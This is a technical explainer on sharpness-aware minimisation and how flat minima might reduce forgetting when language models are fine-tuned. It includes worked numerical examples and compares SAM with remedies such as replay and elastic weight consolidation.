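# Sharpness-aware minimisation in fine-tuning: flat minima, forgetting and conflicts between successive updates

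## Fine-tuning, forgetting and the shape of the loss

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a method for training neural networks. Ordinary training lowers a model's error at the exact setting of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. SAM also lowers the error at nearby settings, so that small changes to the trained weights do little harm. Researchers first used it to make image classifiers do better on pictures outside their training data. It later found a second use in language models, which developers train in many rounds. Each round changes weights that earlier rounds set, and abilities from those rounds sometimes get worse. If SAM makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its weights, it might also make the model less sensitive to further training.

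### Loss, gradient and AdamW

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5 and 0.11 if it was 0.9. The average over a large body of text is the loss L(θ), where θ stands for all the model's weights.

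The gradient ∇L(θ) lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The standard choice for language models is a refinement of this rule called AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. Leaving aside a correction for the first few steps, the update is:

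θ ← θ − η( m / (√v + ε) + λθ )

Dividing by √v makes a weight whose gradients are always tiny move about as far as one whose gradients are always large. The constant ε only prevents division by zero. The term λθ is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at the same rate. Earlier software added it to the gradient, so weights with large gradients shrank less than the others. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team pretrained all six of its open models with AdamW, at peak learning rates from 0.0008 for the smallest (0.9 billion parameters) to 0.00014 for the largest (375 billion).

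### The stages of training

Each stage of a language model's training starts from the weights that the previous stage produced. In the first stage, pretraining, which uses most of the computing, the model learns to predict the next token in web text, code, mathematics and scientific papers. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) trained the open model Olmo 3 on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of this data, then on 100 billion tokens of more selective data in a phase called mid-training, then on 50 or 100 billion tokens to adapt it to long documents. Mid-training often coincides with annealing, the last phase of pretraining, in which developers lower the learning rate; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats the two words as near-synonyms. The model that these phases produce is called the base model.

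Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model on example prompts with good answers. The loss is the same as before, but only the answer's tokens count. A prompt x and an answer y contribute −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₍before t₎) to the loss, in the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) with the sign flipped to make it a loss.

After SFT, many developers train the model on preference data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against those of a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. The last stage is often reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring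 answers more likely.

The order of post-training stages varies. For its largest model, the K2 Team skipped DPO, trained five specialists with RL, merged their weights, and then ran SFT. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes post-training as continuing after release through successive versions of the deployed model, and says each round risks eroding what earlier rounds established.

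Fine-tuning may change every weight, which is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to keep each pretrained weight matrix W₀ frozen and to train a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA

W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. If W₀ is a square matrix of side 12,288, a size used in GPT-3, and r is 4, B and A together hold 98,304 numbers, compared with about 151 million in W₀. A starts at random values and B at zero, so BA is zero at first and training begins from the unchanged model. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

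The total change that a round of training makes to the weights is its displacement, Δ. With LoRA, Δ is BA times a fixed scale factor. A low rank restricts the directions in which Δ can point but not its length, so LoRA can still damage old abilities. A developer who stores A and B separately can remove them to recover the old model, but this also removes the new skill.

### Forgetting

Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities after later training, measured on data from before that training. The problem is older than language models, and *CapTrack* (2026) begins its account of "catastrophic forgetting" with 1989 work by McCloskey and Cohen.

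In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with 14 billion parameters, only on mathematics. A larger model wrote the worked solutions, and the team kept those that reached the right answer. The average score on four maths benchmarks rose from 27.7 to 49.8, but the average on four tests that need little reasoning fell from 45.7 to 21.1. On one of these, IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions about the form of its answer, the score fell from 69.2 to 42.3. When the team trained the same base model on the same questions with RL, it averaged 53.8 on maths and 53.2 on the other tests. How much a model forgets when it learns mathematics therefore depends a good deal on the training method.

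Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the same pattern in eight popular maths-tuned models. Compared with the models they started from, their average score rose from 11.3 to 56.0 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but fell from 71.3 to 52.7 on IFEval. In one example, a tuned model solved a polynomial problem correctly but used a capital R, breaking an instruction to write only in lowercase.

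A benchmark score alone does not show whether a fine-tuned model has lost an ability or has only stopped giving its answers in the expected form. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (2025), maths-only tuning raised maths accuracy from 3.1% to 12.0% and cut accuracy on language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) from 81.0% to 16.5%. Language inference usually has three possible labels, so guessing would score about 33%. A result that far below chance suggests a problem with the form of the answers. *Continual Learning in Transition* reports work on such "spurious forgetting", in which the knowledge is still there and modest measures recover it.

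*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) found low to moderate forgetting in most training pipelines. The study compared nearly 30 widely used models with the checkpoints they came from, on 12 benchmarks. It counted the questions that a model got right before a stage of training and wrong after it, then subtracted the number expected from guessing. Without this correction, two models that guessed at random on yes-or-no questions would show 25% forgetting. The worst losses were in questions about culture and factual knowledge. Training on a single subject with no other data mixed in, as in the maths experiments, is probably close to the worst case. Larger models tended to forget less, but an earlier study cited in the survey found that forgetting got worse between one and seven billion parameters.

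A forgetting score means little without a score for the new task, because a developer can avoid all forgetting by not training. Researchers call the tension between keeping old abilities (stability) and learning new ones (plasticity) the stability–plasticity dilemma. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) deal with it by fine-tuning one base model many times under different settings and recording each run's loss on the new task and on pretraining data. The best runs form a learning–forgetting frontier, which shows the least forgetting achievable at each level of success on the new task. Comparing two frontiers is much fairer than comparing two single runs, because one run may forget less simply because it trained more gently.

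The obvious remedy is to mix old data in with the new. This can work very well. In the mixed-training experiments, equal parts of maths and language inference gave the same 12.0% on maths and 86.2% on inference. But it requires the old data, or something like it, and the makers of many models do not disclose what they trained on. In *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) gave that as a reason to look for a remedy in the optimiser instead, and chose SAM.

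### Flat and sharp minima

The loss landscape is the loss seen as a surface over all possible settings of the weights. With two weights, a and b, it is an ordinary surface over a map, and training moves downhill until it comes to rest near the bottom of some valley. Consider two such valleys:

Sharp: L = 25(a + b)² + ½(a − b)²

Flat: L = (a + b)² + ½(a − b)²

Both reach zero at a = b = 0, so the two models have the same final training loss. They differ in how their loss changes when something moves the weights.

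| | Sharp | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at a = 0, b = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss at a = 0.1, b = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Loss at a = 0.1, b = −0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Eigenvalues of the Hessian | 100 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 102 | 6 |

The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the surface curves in each direction. In the sharp valley its rows are (51, 49) and (49, 51). Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along two perpendicular directions. The curvature is 100 where both weights rise equally and 2 where one rises as the other falls by the same amount. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, 51 + 51, and equals the sum of the eigenvalues. Dividing the trace by the number of weights gives the average curvature over all directions.

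"Sharpness" can therefore mean several things. The largest eigenvalue describes the worst direction and the trace describes the average one. Neither need describe the direction in which fine-tuning actually goes. For that, Watts and colleagues use directional sharpness, which for a move u is

κ(u) = uᵀHu / ‖u‖²

In the sharp valley, a move that changes a alone has directional sharpness 51. In either valley, a move that raises a and lowers b has directional sharpness 2 and increases the loss by 0.02. A model can therefore have a large top eigenvalue and still see almost no increase in loss, depending on the direction in which later training moves its weights. The Hessian H of a model with a billion weights would have a billion billion entries, so researchers don't write it out. They estimate these quantities by multiplying H with chosen vectors.

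### Three meanings of conflict

Work on fine-tuning uses "conflict" for problems that have little in common. In a knowledge conflict, facts contradict each other, as when a model's answer names one person as the head of a company and a new document names a successor. Fine-tuning should replace the old answer in this case, so a method that preserves it would be unsuitable.

Gradient conflict arises within a single training step that has two objectives, such as giving useful answers and refusing dangerous requests. If the two gradients have a negative inner product, a small gradient step on one loss raises the other. Both gradients are available during the step, so a developer can detect the conflict and adjust the update.

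Interference is the damage that a later update does to what an earlier one taught, and it is the main subject here. The maths-tuned models are an example. No theorem contradicts an instruction to write in lowercase, and the data for the old ability were absent from the later training, so there was no second gradient to compare. Even with the old data to hand, the comparison could have missed the danger at the start. At an exact minimum of the old loss the old gradient is zero, and so is its inner product with anything. In the sharp valley, new training that pushes both weights upwards meets no gradient conflict on its first step and still ends at a loss of 1.00. The curvature does the damage. (Real pretraining stops short of an exact minimum, so some slope usually remains.)

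Some developers already take precautions against interference. The Instella-MoE model has a router that sends each token to a few of 64 specialised sub-networks. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) report in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* that during the DPO stage they switched off the rules that balance the load among the sub-networks, to keep preference training from disturbing the routing.

Researchers first took an interest in flat minima to explain why a network that fits its training data should also do well on new data. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that the weights at a flat minimum can be written down with low precision without raising the loss much. The network therefore has a shorter description, and networks that are simpler in this sense should overfit less. Nitish Keskar and colleagues revived the idea in 2017 with experiments in which training on large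 batches tended to end in sharp minima and give worse results on test data than training on small ones. Researchers still dispute how far flatness explains performance on new data, as Watts and colleagues note, partly because rewriting the same network with different parameters can change its measured sharpness. For protection against forgetting, a flat minimum need only keep the loss on the old data low when the weights move.

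## How sharpness-aware minimisation computes an update

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, gave SAM an exact target, the highest loss anywhere within a distance ρ of the current weights θ:

minimise over θ: max L(θ + ε), taken over all ε with |ε| ≤ ρ

Here ε is a change to all the weights at once, and |ε| is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. (This ε is unrelated to the small constant in AdamW that has the same name.) The developer chooses the radius ρ. The highest loss within a distance of 0.1 from the bottom is 0.5 for the sharp valley in the table above, where the largest eigenvalue is 100, and 0.02 for the flat valley. The new objective therefore separates the two valleys, which the ordinary loss can't do.

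### From the objective to an algorithm

Finding the true maximum would take a separate optimisation at every training step. Foret and colleagues replaced it with an estimate. For a short ε the loss is nearly linear:

L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀε, where g = ∇L(θ)

Among all vectors no longer than ρ, the one with the largest inner product with g points the same way as g and uses the full length:

ε = ρg / |g|

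The estimated worst point therefore lies a distance ρ straight uphill, and the linear formula puts the loss there at L(θ) + ρ|g|.

Training then needs the gradient of that uphill loss with respect to θ. Because ε depends on g, it changes with θ, so the chain rule adds a term containing the Hessian. Foret and colleagues dropped this term and used the plain gradient at the uphill point. For a given curvature, the dropped term is about ρ²/|g| in size, so it is negligible while the gradient is large but not near a minimum, where the gradient is small. Consistent with this, they found that the updates with and without the term pointed almost the same way for the first half of training, then diverged as the model converged. The version without the term, which takes less compute, also had lower test error, which they could not explain. Later work such as *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves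 Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) starts from the same approximation.

One step of the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Compute the gradient g of the batch's loss at θ.
3. Compute ε = ρg/|g| and move the weights to θ + ε.
4. Compute the gradient g′ of the same batch's loss at θ + ε.
5. Go back to θ and update it: θ ← θ − ηg′.

The uphill move in line 3 is temporary and serves only to measure the slope at another point. Lines 2 and 4 each need a full forward and backward pass through the network, so a step takes about twice as long as an ordinary one. It also needs memory for a second copy of the weights. In *Bi-LoRA*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) give this extra memory as a reason for one of several variants that use fewer resources.

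As an example, the bowl-shaped loss L = ½(10x² + y²) has two weights, x and y, and is ten times as curved in x as in y. At the point (0.1, 1) the loss is 0.55 and the gradient is (10x, y) = (1, 1), with length 1.414. With ρ = 0.1, ε is (0.071, 0.071), so the uphill point is (0.171, 1.071). The gradient there is (1.71, 1.07). With a learning rate of 0.05, gradient descent would move from (0.1, 1) to (0.05, 0.95), while SAM moves to (0.015, 0.946). SAM's step is much larger than gradient descent's in x, the more curved direction, and nearly the same in y.

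The linear estimate works well in this case. The loss at SAM's uphill point is 0.719, and the true maximum within the radius is 0.725. Foret and colleagues tested the estimate on real networks by taking up to five uphill steps instead of one. Near the end of training, the extra steps found points with higher loss, but the test error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, stayed at about 2.8%.

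### The original results and the theorem behind them

Foret and colleagues measured SAM's effect on image classification and did not test for forgetting. On CIFAR-10, SAM cut the error of one wide network from 2.2% to 1.6%. In the CIFAR experiments, they gave ordinary training twice as many passes through the data because each SAM update takes twice the computation. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, SAM cut the error of a 152-layer network from 20.3% to 18.4%. The largest of these gains came when they randomly changed 80% of the training labels in CIFAR-10. Ordinary training then reached 26.2% accuracy on clean test pictures, and SAM reached 77.9%.

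They motivated the method with a theorem. With high probability over the choice of training set,

loss on new data ≤ max L(θ + ε) over |ε| ≤ ρ, plus h(|θ|²/ρ²)

where L is the training loss and h is an increasing function. The theorem assumes that adding random noise to the weights does not lower the average loss on new data, which is reasonable for a finished model but can fail for arbitrary weights.

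The theorem is a weak explanation of the results. According to its proof, the right-hand side exceeds 1 whenever |θ|² is above ρ²(exp(4n/k) − 1), for n training examples and k weights. With 50,000 examples, ten million weights and ρ = 0.05, any weight vector longer than about 0.007 passes that threshold. If the loss cannot exceed 1, the bound then carries no information. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, also objected that the proof concerns random changes to the weights, and that replacing them with the worst change only makes the bound looser. In their experiments, however, SAM's uphill changes helped and random changes barely did.

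### A penalty on the length of the gradient

A Taylor expansion gives a better idea of what SAM does. Expanding the gradient at the uphill point around θ gives

g′ = g + ρHg/|g| + terms of order ρ²

In the bowl, H has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, so the middle term is 0.1 × (10, 1)/1.414 = (0.71, 0.07). Adding it to (1, 1) gives the (1.71, 1.07) found above. The match is exact because the bowl's curvature is constant.

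The expression g + ρHg/|g| is also the gradient of L + ρ|∇L|, so to first order in ρ, SAM is ordinary training with a penalty on the length of the gradient. Computing the penalty's gradient directly would require a product with the Hessian. SAM approximates that product with one extra gradient computation, since g′ − g ≈ ρHg/|g|.

But this penalty is zero at every minimum, sharp or flat, because the gradient is zero there, so it can't by itself explain why SAM would prefer one minimum to another. Wen, Ma and Li (2022) pointed out in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* that the preference depends on the next term in the expansion.

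### How SAM moves between equally good minima

The bowl has a single minimum and the same curvature everywhere, so SAM has nothing to choose between. A trough does better as an example:

L = ½(1 + y²)x²

Every point with x = 0 has zero loss, so the floor of the trough is a line of equally good minima. The curvature across the trough is 1 + y², which is 5 at y = 2 and 1 at y = 0.

At (0.01, 2), near the floor, the ordinary gradient is ((1 + y²)x, yx²) = (0.05, 0.0002). Its y-component is tiny and disappears as x shrinks, so gradient descent from this point reaches the floor and stops with y still within 0.0001 of 2.

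For SAM with ρ = 0.1, the gradient points almost straight across the trough, so ε is very nearly (0.1, 0). The pull on y at the uphill point is

y(x + ρ)² = yx² + 2ρxy + ρ²y = 0.0002 + 0.004 + 0.02

which comes to about 0.0242, or 121 times the ordinary pull. It moves y down towards zero, where the trough is flatter. The gradient-length penalty supplies only the 0.004, and that part fades as x approaches zero. The 0.02 does not depend on x at all. It equals ½ρ² times the rate at which the crosswise curvature changes with y, so it amounts to a small, steady push towards flatter ground. At a learning rate of 0.1, about 500 steps bring y from 2 to 1 and reduce the crosswise curvature from 5 to 2. The training loss on the floor is zero throughout.

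Dividing by |g| gives ε the full length ρ however small the gradient gets. Near a minimum, each step therefore overshoots to the other side, so SAM never quite settles and can keep drifting. The formula for ε is undefined when the gradient is exactly zero, but this almost never happens in training.

### Which sharpness falls

In the trough only one direction is curved, so the largest eigenvalue and the trace are equal. With more curved directions they differ, and Wen and colleagues worked out which of them SAM reduces. They assumed that η and ρ are small and that the minima form a smooth surface, like the trough's floor. Under these assumptions, SAM first follows the same path as gradient descent down to the surface, then drifts along it over a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηρ²). With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, 1/(ηρ²) is 4,000.

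| Method | What falls during the drift |
|---|---|
| SAM, with g computed on all the training data | Largest eigenvalue of the Hessian |
| SAM, with g computed on one example | Trace of the Hessian |
| Exact minimisation of the loss at the uphill point | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue |

The last row describes what would happen if training fully minimised the loss at θ + ρg/|g|, without the shortcut. Training would then favour minima with one very gentle direction, however steep the others, which is not what the method is meant to do. SAM reduces the largest eigenvalue because of the shortcut, which Foret and colleagues took to save computation.

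Overshooting leads SAM to probe the direction with the largest eigenvalue. In the bowl, with a learning rate of 0.05, SAM ends up hopping between x = 0.033 and x = −0.033 while y shrinks to zero. Wen and colleagues proved that in any such bowl, at a small enough learning rate, SAM settles into this motion along the steepest direction from almost every starting point. The gradient and ε then lie along that direction too, so the steady push from the trough example acts on the largest eigenvalue.

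With a batch size of one, each step uses the loss surface of a single example. At a minimum where the model fits every example exactly, a single example's Hessian has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so its largest eigenvalue equals its trace. Over many steps, SAM reduces the average of these traces, which is the trace of the full Hessian. The proof assumes that the model outputs a single number, so it doesn't apply to language models.

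Practical training uses batches between these extremes, and Wen and colleagues left general batch sizes as an open problem. Two examples in the same training set can have different steepest directions, and then no point aligns with both. Watts and colleagues trained language models with SAM using small batches and expected the trace to fall, which is a sensible guess but doesn't follow from the theorem.

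SAM does greatly reduce sharpness in image classifiers. Foret and colleagues found a largest eigenvalue of about 24 after ordinary training of a wide network on CIFAR-10 and about 1.0 after SAM. The drift along the floor also fits an experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who switched methods partway through training. Turning SAM on for about the last tenth of training clearly improved test error. On CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes, starting with SAM and switching to ordinary training within the first 70% of the run gave no lasting benefit. The network that switched to SAM late ended in the same loss basin as the ordinarily trained one, with no ridge of high loss between them. SAM therefore seems able to improve a model that ordinary training has nearly finished, which matters for applying it to an existing language model.

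### Perturbing on a few examples at a time

The objective uses the loss on the whole training set, but the algorithm computes ε from a batch, and the gains depend on this difference. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared four ways of training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all with batches of 128 for the final gradient. One was ordinary training. Before computing that gradient, the other three moved the weights in a random direction, uphill on the full training set's loss, or uphill on the loss of the batch alone. Only moving uphill on the batch loss substantially improved test error.

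When several processors share a batch, each can compute its own perturbation ε from its own m examples, and the processors then average the resulting gradients. Foret and colleagues found that performance on new data improved as m fell. *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (2025) describes this pattern as widely observed, and notes that separate perturbations also avoid a round of communication between processors. A very small m uses the hardware inefficiently, so in practice the choice of m balances performance on new data against efficiency.

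It is less clear why small groups help. A single uphill step comes closer to the true maximum when fewer examples are involved, but this does not seem to explain the benefit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that getting closer by taking ten steps instead of one did not improve test error. On CIFAR-10, the extra steps mainly moved the best ρ from 0.1 to 0.05. The benefit also does not seem to come from an interaction with batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using statistics of the current batch, because it remained when they used normalisation that does not depend on the batch.

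Experiments also count against flatness as a full explanation of performance on new data. In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022), raising ρ lowered the largest Hessian eigenvalue at both small and large batch sizes, but test accuracy rose only with small batches and fell slightly with large ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion similarly found that a network trained by SAM with batches of 1,024 reached a flatter minimum than one trained normally with batches of 128, but had a higher CIFAR-10 error, at 6.80% against 6.17%. These experiments do not show whether flatness reduces forgetting, because none of them moved the weights after training.

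### Choosing the radius, and using SAM with AdamW

Foret and colleagues tried six values of ρ between 0.01 and 0.5 and recommended 0.05 as a default, though the best value varied from 0.02 to 0.2 across their CIFAR networks. If ρ is too small, SAM reduces to ordinary training, and if it is too large, the gradient comes from a point too far away to give much information about the current weights. The best ρ also depends on the formula for ε. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion left out the division by |g|, so that ε was ρg, and the best ρ rose from 0.2 to 0.3. Test error was 4.15% without the division and 3.94% with it, so the division is not essential to SAM's benefit on new data.

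For language models of 20 to 150 million parameters, Watts and colleagues chose a ρ of 0.05 after small-scale tuning. Since ρ is the length of the whole change, each weight in a large model changes very little. In a model with 60 million weights, a radius of 0.05 is about 0.0000065 per weight. An AdamW step that moved every weight by 0.0001 would have a length of about 0.77, some fifteen times the radius. SAM thus probes a much smaller region than a round of fine-tuning crosses, so it can protect against forgetting only if the flatness extends well beyond ρ.

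To combine SAM with AdamW, we replace g with the uphill gradient g′ in the running averages m and v, and leave the weight decay term as it was. The perturbation ε still comes from the raw gradient, without AdamW's scaling. AdamW's scaling makes SAM's effect harder to predict than with plain gradient descent. On the first step, after the correction for early steps, m/√v is +1 or −1 for every weight, apart from the effect of the small constant. In the bowl, AdamW would therefore make the same first move whether it received (1, 1) or (1.71, 1.07). Differences build up later, as the gradients vary in size and change sign. Wen and colleagues say their analysis leaves out momentum (the running average of gradients), weight decay and normalisation layers. Language models normally train with all three, so which kind of sharpness SAM reduces in them has to be measured.

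### Effects other than flatness

An optimiser has an implicit bias if it tends towards some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well, even though no term in the loss favours them. SAM's tendency towards flat minima is one such bias. Recent theoretical work has found others in SAM, mostly in networks simple enough to solve analytically.

The diagonal linear network is a popular test case. Its output is a weighted sum of the inputs, β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, but each coefficient β is a product of several trainable weights, one per layer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied a two-layer version on a regression problem in which only a few inputs matter. Gradient descent finds sparser solutions, with most coefficients near zero, when the initial weights are small. They proved that SAM ends where gradient descent would have ended from smaller initial weights, so its solutions are sparser.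 The effect is typically about n times as strong when SAM computes a separate ε for each of the n training examples as when it computes one for all of them. At least in this model, this offers an explanation for the benefit of small groups that does not depend on sharpness.

Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, studied the same kind of network on classification, where the loss keeps falling as the weights grow and never reaches a minimum. With one layer, SAM ends up with the same classifier as gradient descent, whatever the value of ρ. With two layers it takes a different route. For a single training example whose features have strengths μ₁, μ₂ and so on, the coefficient of feature j grows at the rate

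2μⱼ(1 − ρμⱼ/n)

where n is the length of the gradient, up to a factor shared by all features. Suppose the strengths are 1 and 2 and ρ is 1. When n is 10, the rates are 1.8 and 3.2, so the strong feature grows faster, as it always does under gradient descent. When n is 2.5, the rates are 1.2 and 0.8, and the weak feature grows faster. Since n is small early in training if the weights start small, SAM can rely on weak features first and move to strong ones later. From a still smaller start, every coefficient shrinks to zero and the network learns nothing. Moon and colleagues trace all this to the division by |g|, the same step that keeps SAM moving along the floor of the trough.

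They also proved that SAM's classifier eventually points in the same direction as gradient descent's, provided the loss goes to zero and the direction of SAM's classifier converges. The difference therefore applies to training that stops after a finite time, as all real training does. In a test on handwritten digits, an image network trained with SAM gave more weight to faint background pixels than one trained with gradient descent. It is unknown whether something similar happens in language models.

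In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) asked whether the flattest solution is always a good one. They trained small two-layer networks using SAM with a batch size of one, and measured sharpness by the trace. Each input was a list of numbers, all +1 or −1, and the correct label was the product of the first two. A typical run used 100 examples of 30 numbers each.

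In the simplest network, given enough data, all of the flattest solutions follow the rule, and SAM found one of them. If each unit of the first layer also has a constant term, the network can memorise the training examples, get every other input wrong, and still be as flat as any solution that fits the data. SAM failed to find the rule in this case. With a simplified form of layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals one example at a time, some of the flattest solutions also fail on new inputs, but SAM found one that works. Minimising the trace can't explain that success, because the solutions that fail are just as flat.

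This complicates any test of SAM against forgetting, because a model trained with SAM may differ from an ordinary one in the features it relies on as well as in its curvature. If the SAM model forgets less, experimenters can attribute that to flatness only if they measure the curvature along the fine-tuning path and check that it predicts the loss.

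## Theory: when a flat minimum protects old knowledge

Suppose a model has learned task A and now trains on task B, with no more data from A. Write θ for the weights at the end of A, L for the loss on A's data, and Δ for the displacement that training on B produces. The forgetting of A is then L(θ + Δ) − L(θ). Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, estimated it with a second-order Taylor expansion around θ:

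L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) ≈ ∇L·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

The gradient ∇L and the Hessian H both belong to A's loss at the old weights. The first term is the effect of any remaining slope, and the second is the effect of curvature. If training on A ended near a minimum, the slope is close to zero and curvature does nearly all the damage. Watts and colleagues write the curvature term as

forgetting ≈ ½ × |Δ|² × κ(Δ)

where κ(Δ) is the directional sharpness of A's loss along the line from the old weights to the new ones. Task B enters only through Δ. The case for SAM rests on the last factor: if training on A lowers H, then κ(Δ) should be lower for many possible displacements.

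The formula assumes that the gradient of A's loss is small at θ and that Δ is short enough for the Hessian to stay roughly constant along it. In *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less*, Shu, Mu and Dai (2026) show that the errors from these two approximations are of order s|Δ| and |Δ|³ respectively, where s is the length of the remaining gradient. The old weights must also sit at a minimum rather than a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and the curvature term can be negative. The formula describes A's average loss, which can change without a corresponding change in a benchmark score. Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad for a general function, but defended it with evidence that the loss of very large networks is almost convex around a minimum.

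### A worked example

Let A's loss be L = ½(ax² + y²), where a is the curvature along x. The minimum is at x = y = 0.

| a | Δ | Directional sharpness | Rise in A's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | (0.3, 0.4) | 36.64 | 4.58 |
| 10 | (0.3, 0.4) | 4.24 | 0.53 |
| 100 | (0, 0.5) | 1 | 0.125 |
| 10 | (0, 0.5) | 1 | 0.125 |
| 100 | (0.15, 0.2) | 36.64 | 1.15 |

The first four displacements all have length 0.5. Flattening A from a = 100 to a = 10 cuts the damage from 4.58 to 0.53 when B moves the weights by (0.3, 0.4), but doesn't change the damage when B moves them by (0, 0.5), because the weights then don't move along x. In the last row, A is as sharp as in the first, but B moves the weights half as far and does a quarter of the damage.

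Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave an upper bound, ½λ|Δ|², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of H. With a = 100 and a displacement of length 0.5, the bound is 12.5, nearly three times the damage from (0.3, 0.4) and a hundred times the damage from (0, 0.5). The bound is popular because estimating λ takes fairly little compute. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) estimated it for language models from 50 training examples.

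### What each remedy changes

Training on A with SAM changes H. Most other remedies for forgetting leave H unchanged and alter the length or direction of Δ. To compare them, let B's loss be 5(x − 0.3)² + 5(y − 0.4)², which starts at 1.25 and falls to zero at (0.3, 0.4).

| Remedy | Final Δ | Rise in A's loss | B's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, a = 100 | (0.3, 0.4) | 4.58 | 0 |
| SAM during A, a = 10 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.53 | 0 |
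| Stopping halfway | (0.15, 0.2) | 1.15 | 0.31 |
| Replay, or EWC with exact curvatures | (0.027, 0.364) | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Projection that forbids moves along x | (0, 0.4) | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| SAM during A, then replay | (0.15, 0.364) | 0.18 | 0.12 |

In this example, SAM alone doesn't reduce learning on B, because it is applied before B begins. The example favours SAM by assuming that it cuts curvature tenfold without harming performance on A. Each of the other remedies, used alone, reduces learning on B. The last row has the lowest total loss, which is consistent with Watts and colleagues' finding that EWC gave a better learning–forgetting frontier on models pretrained with SAM than with AdamW.

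Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) comes from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. It adds a penalty to B's loss:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here θ* is the list of weights at the end of A, λ is now a constant that the developer chooses, and Fᵢ is the Fisher information of weight i. Developers estimate Fᵢ by averaging the squared gradient with respect to that weight over A's examples. Near a minimum, Fᵢ approximates the second derivative, so with λ = 1 the penalty is ½ΔᵀHΔ with the off-diagonal entries of H set to zero. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that are stiffer for the weights that matter more to A. When they penalised changes to all weights equally, the network forgot less but could not learn B properly.

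Dropping the off-diagonal entries can make EWC's penalty seriously inaccurate. In the sharp valley from the first section, both diagonal entries of H are 51, so EWC's penalty would be 0.51 for both the move (0.1, 0.1) and the move (0.1, −0.1). The true rises in loss are 1.00 and 0.02, respectively.

The Fisher estimate can understate a weight's importance. If a classifier gives the right answer a probability near 1, the gradient on that example is close to zero. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) points out that Fᵢ is then also close to zero, even for weights crucial to the answer. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) likewise warns that a small current gradient does not mean the old behaviour is unimportant.

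Replay mixes A's data into B's training, so A's gradient pulls the weights back towards A's minimum as soon as they leave it. Replay matches EWC in the table only because A's loss there is exactly quadratic, with no interaction between x and y. In real networks, replay has an advantage because it uses A's true loss at the current weights, however far they have moved.

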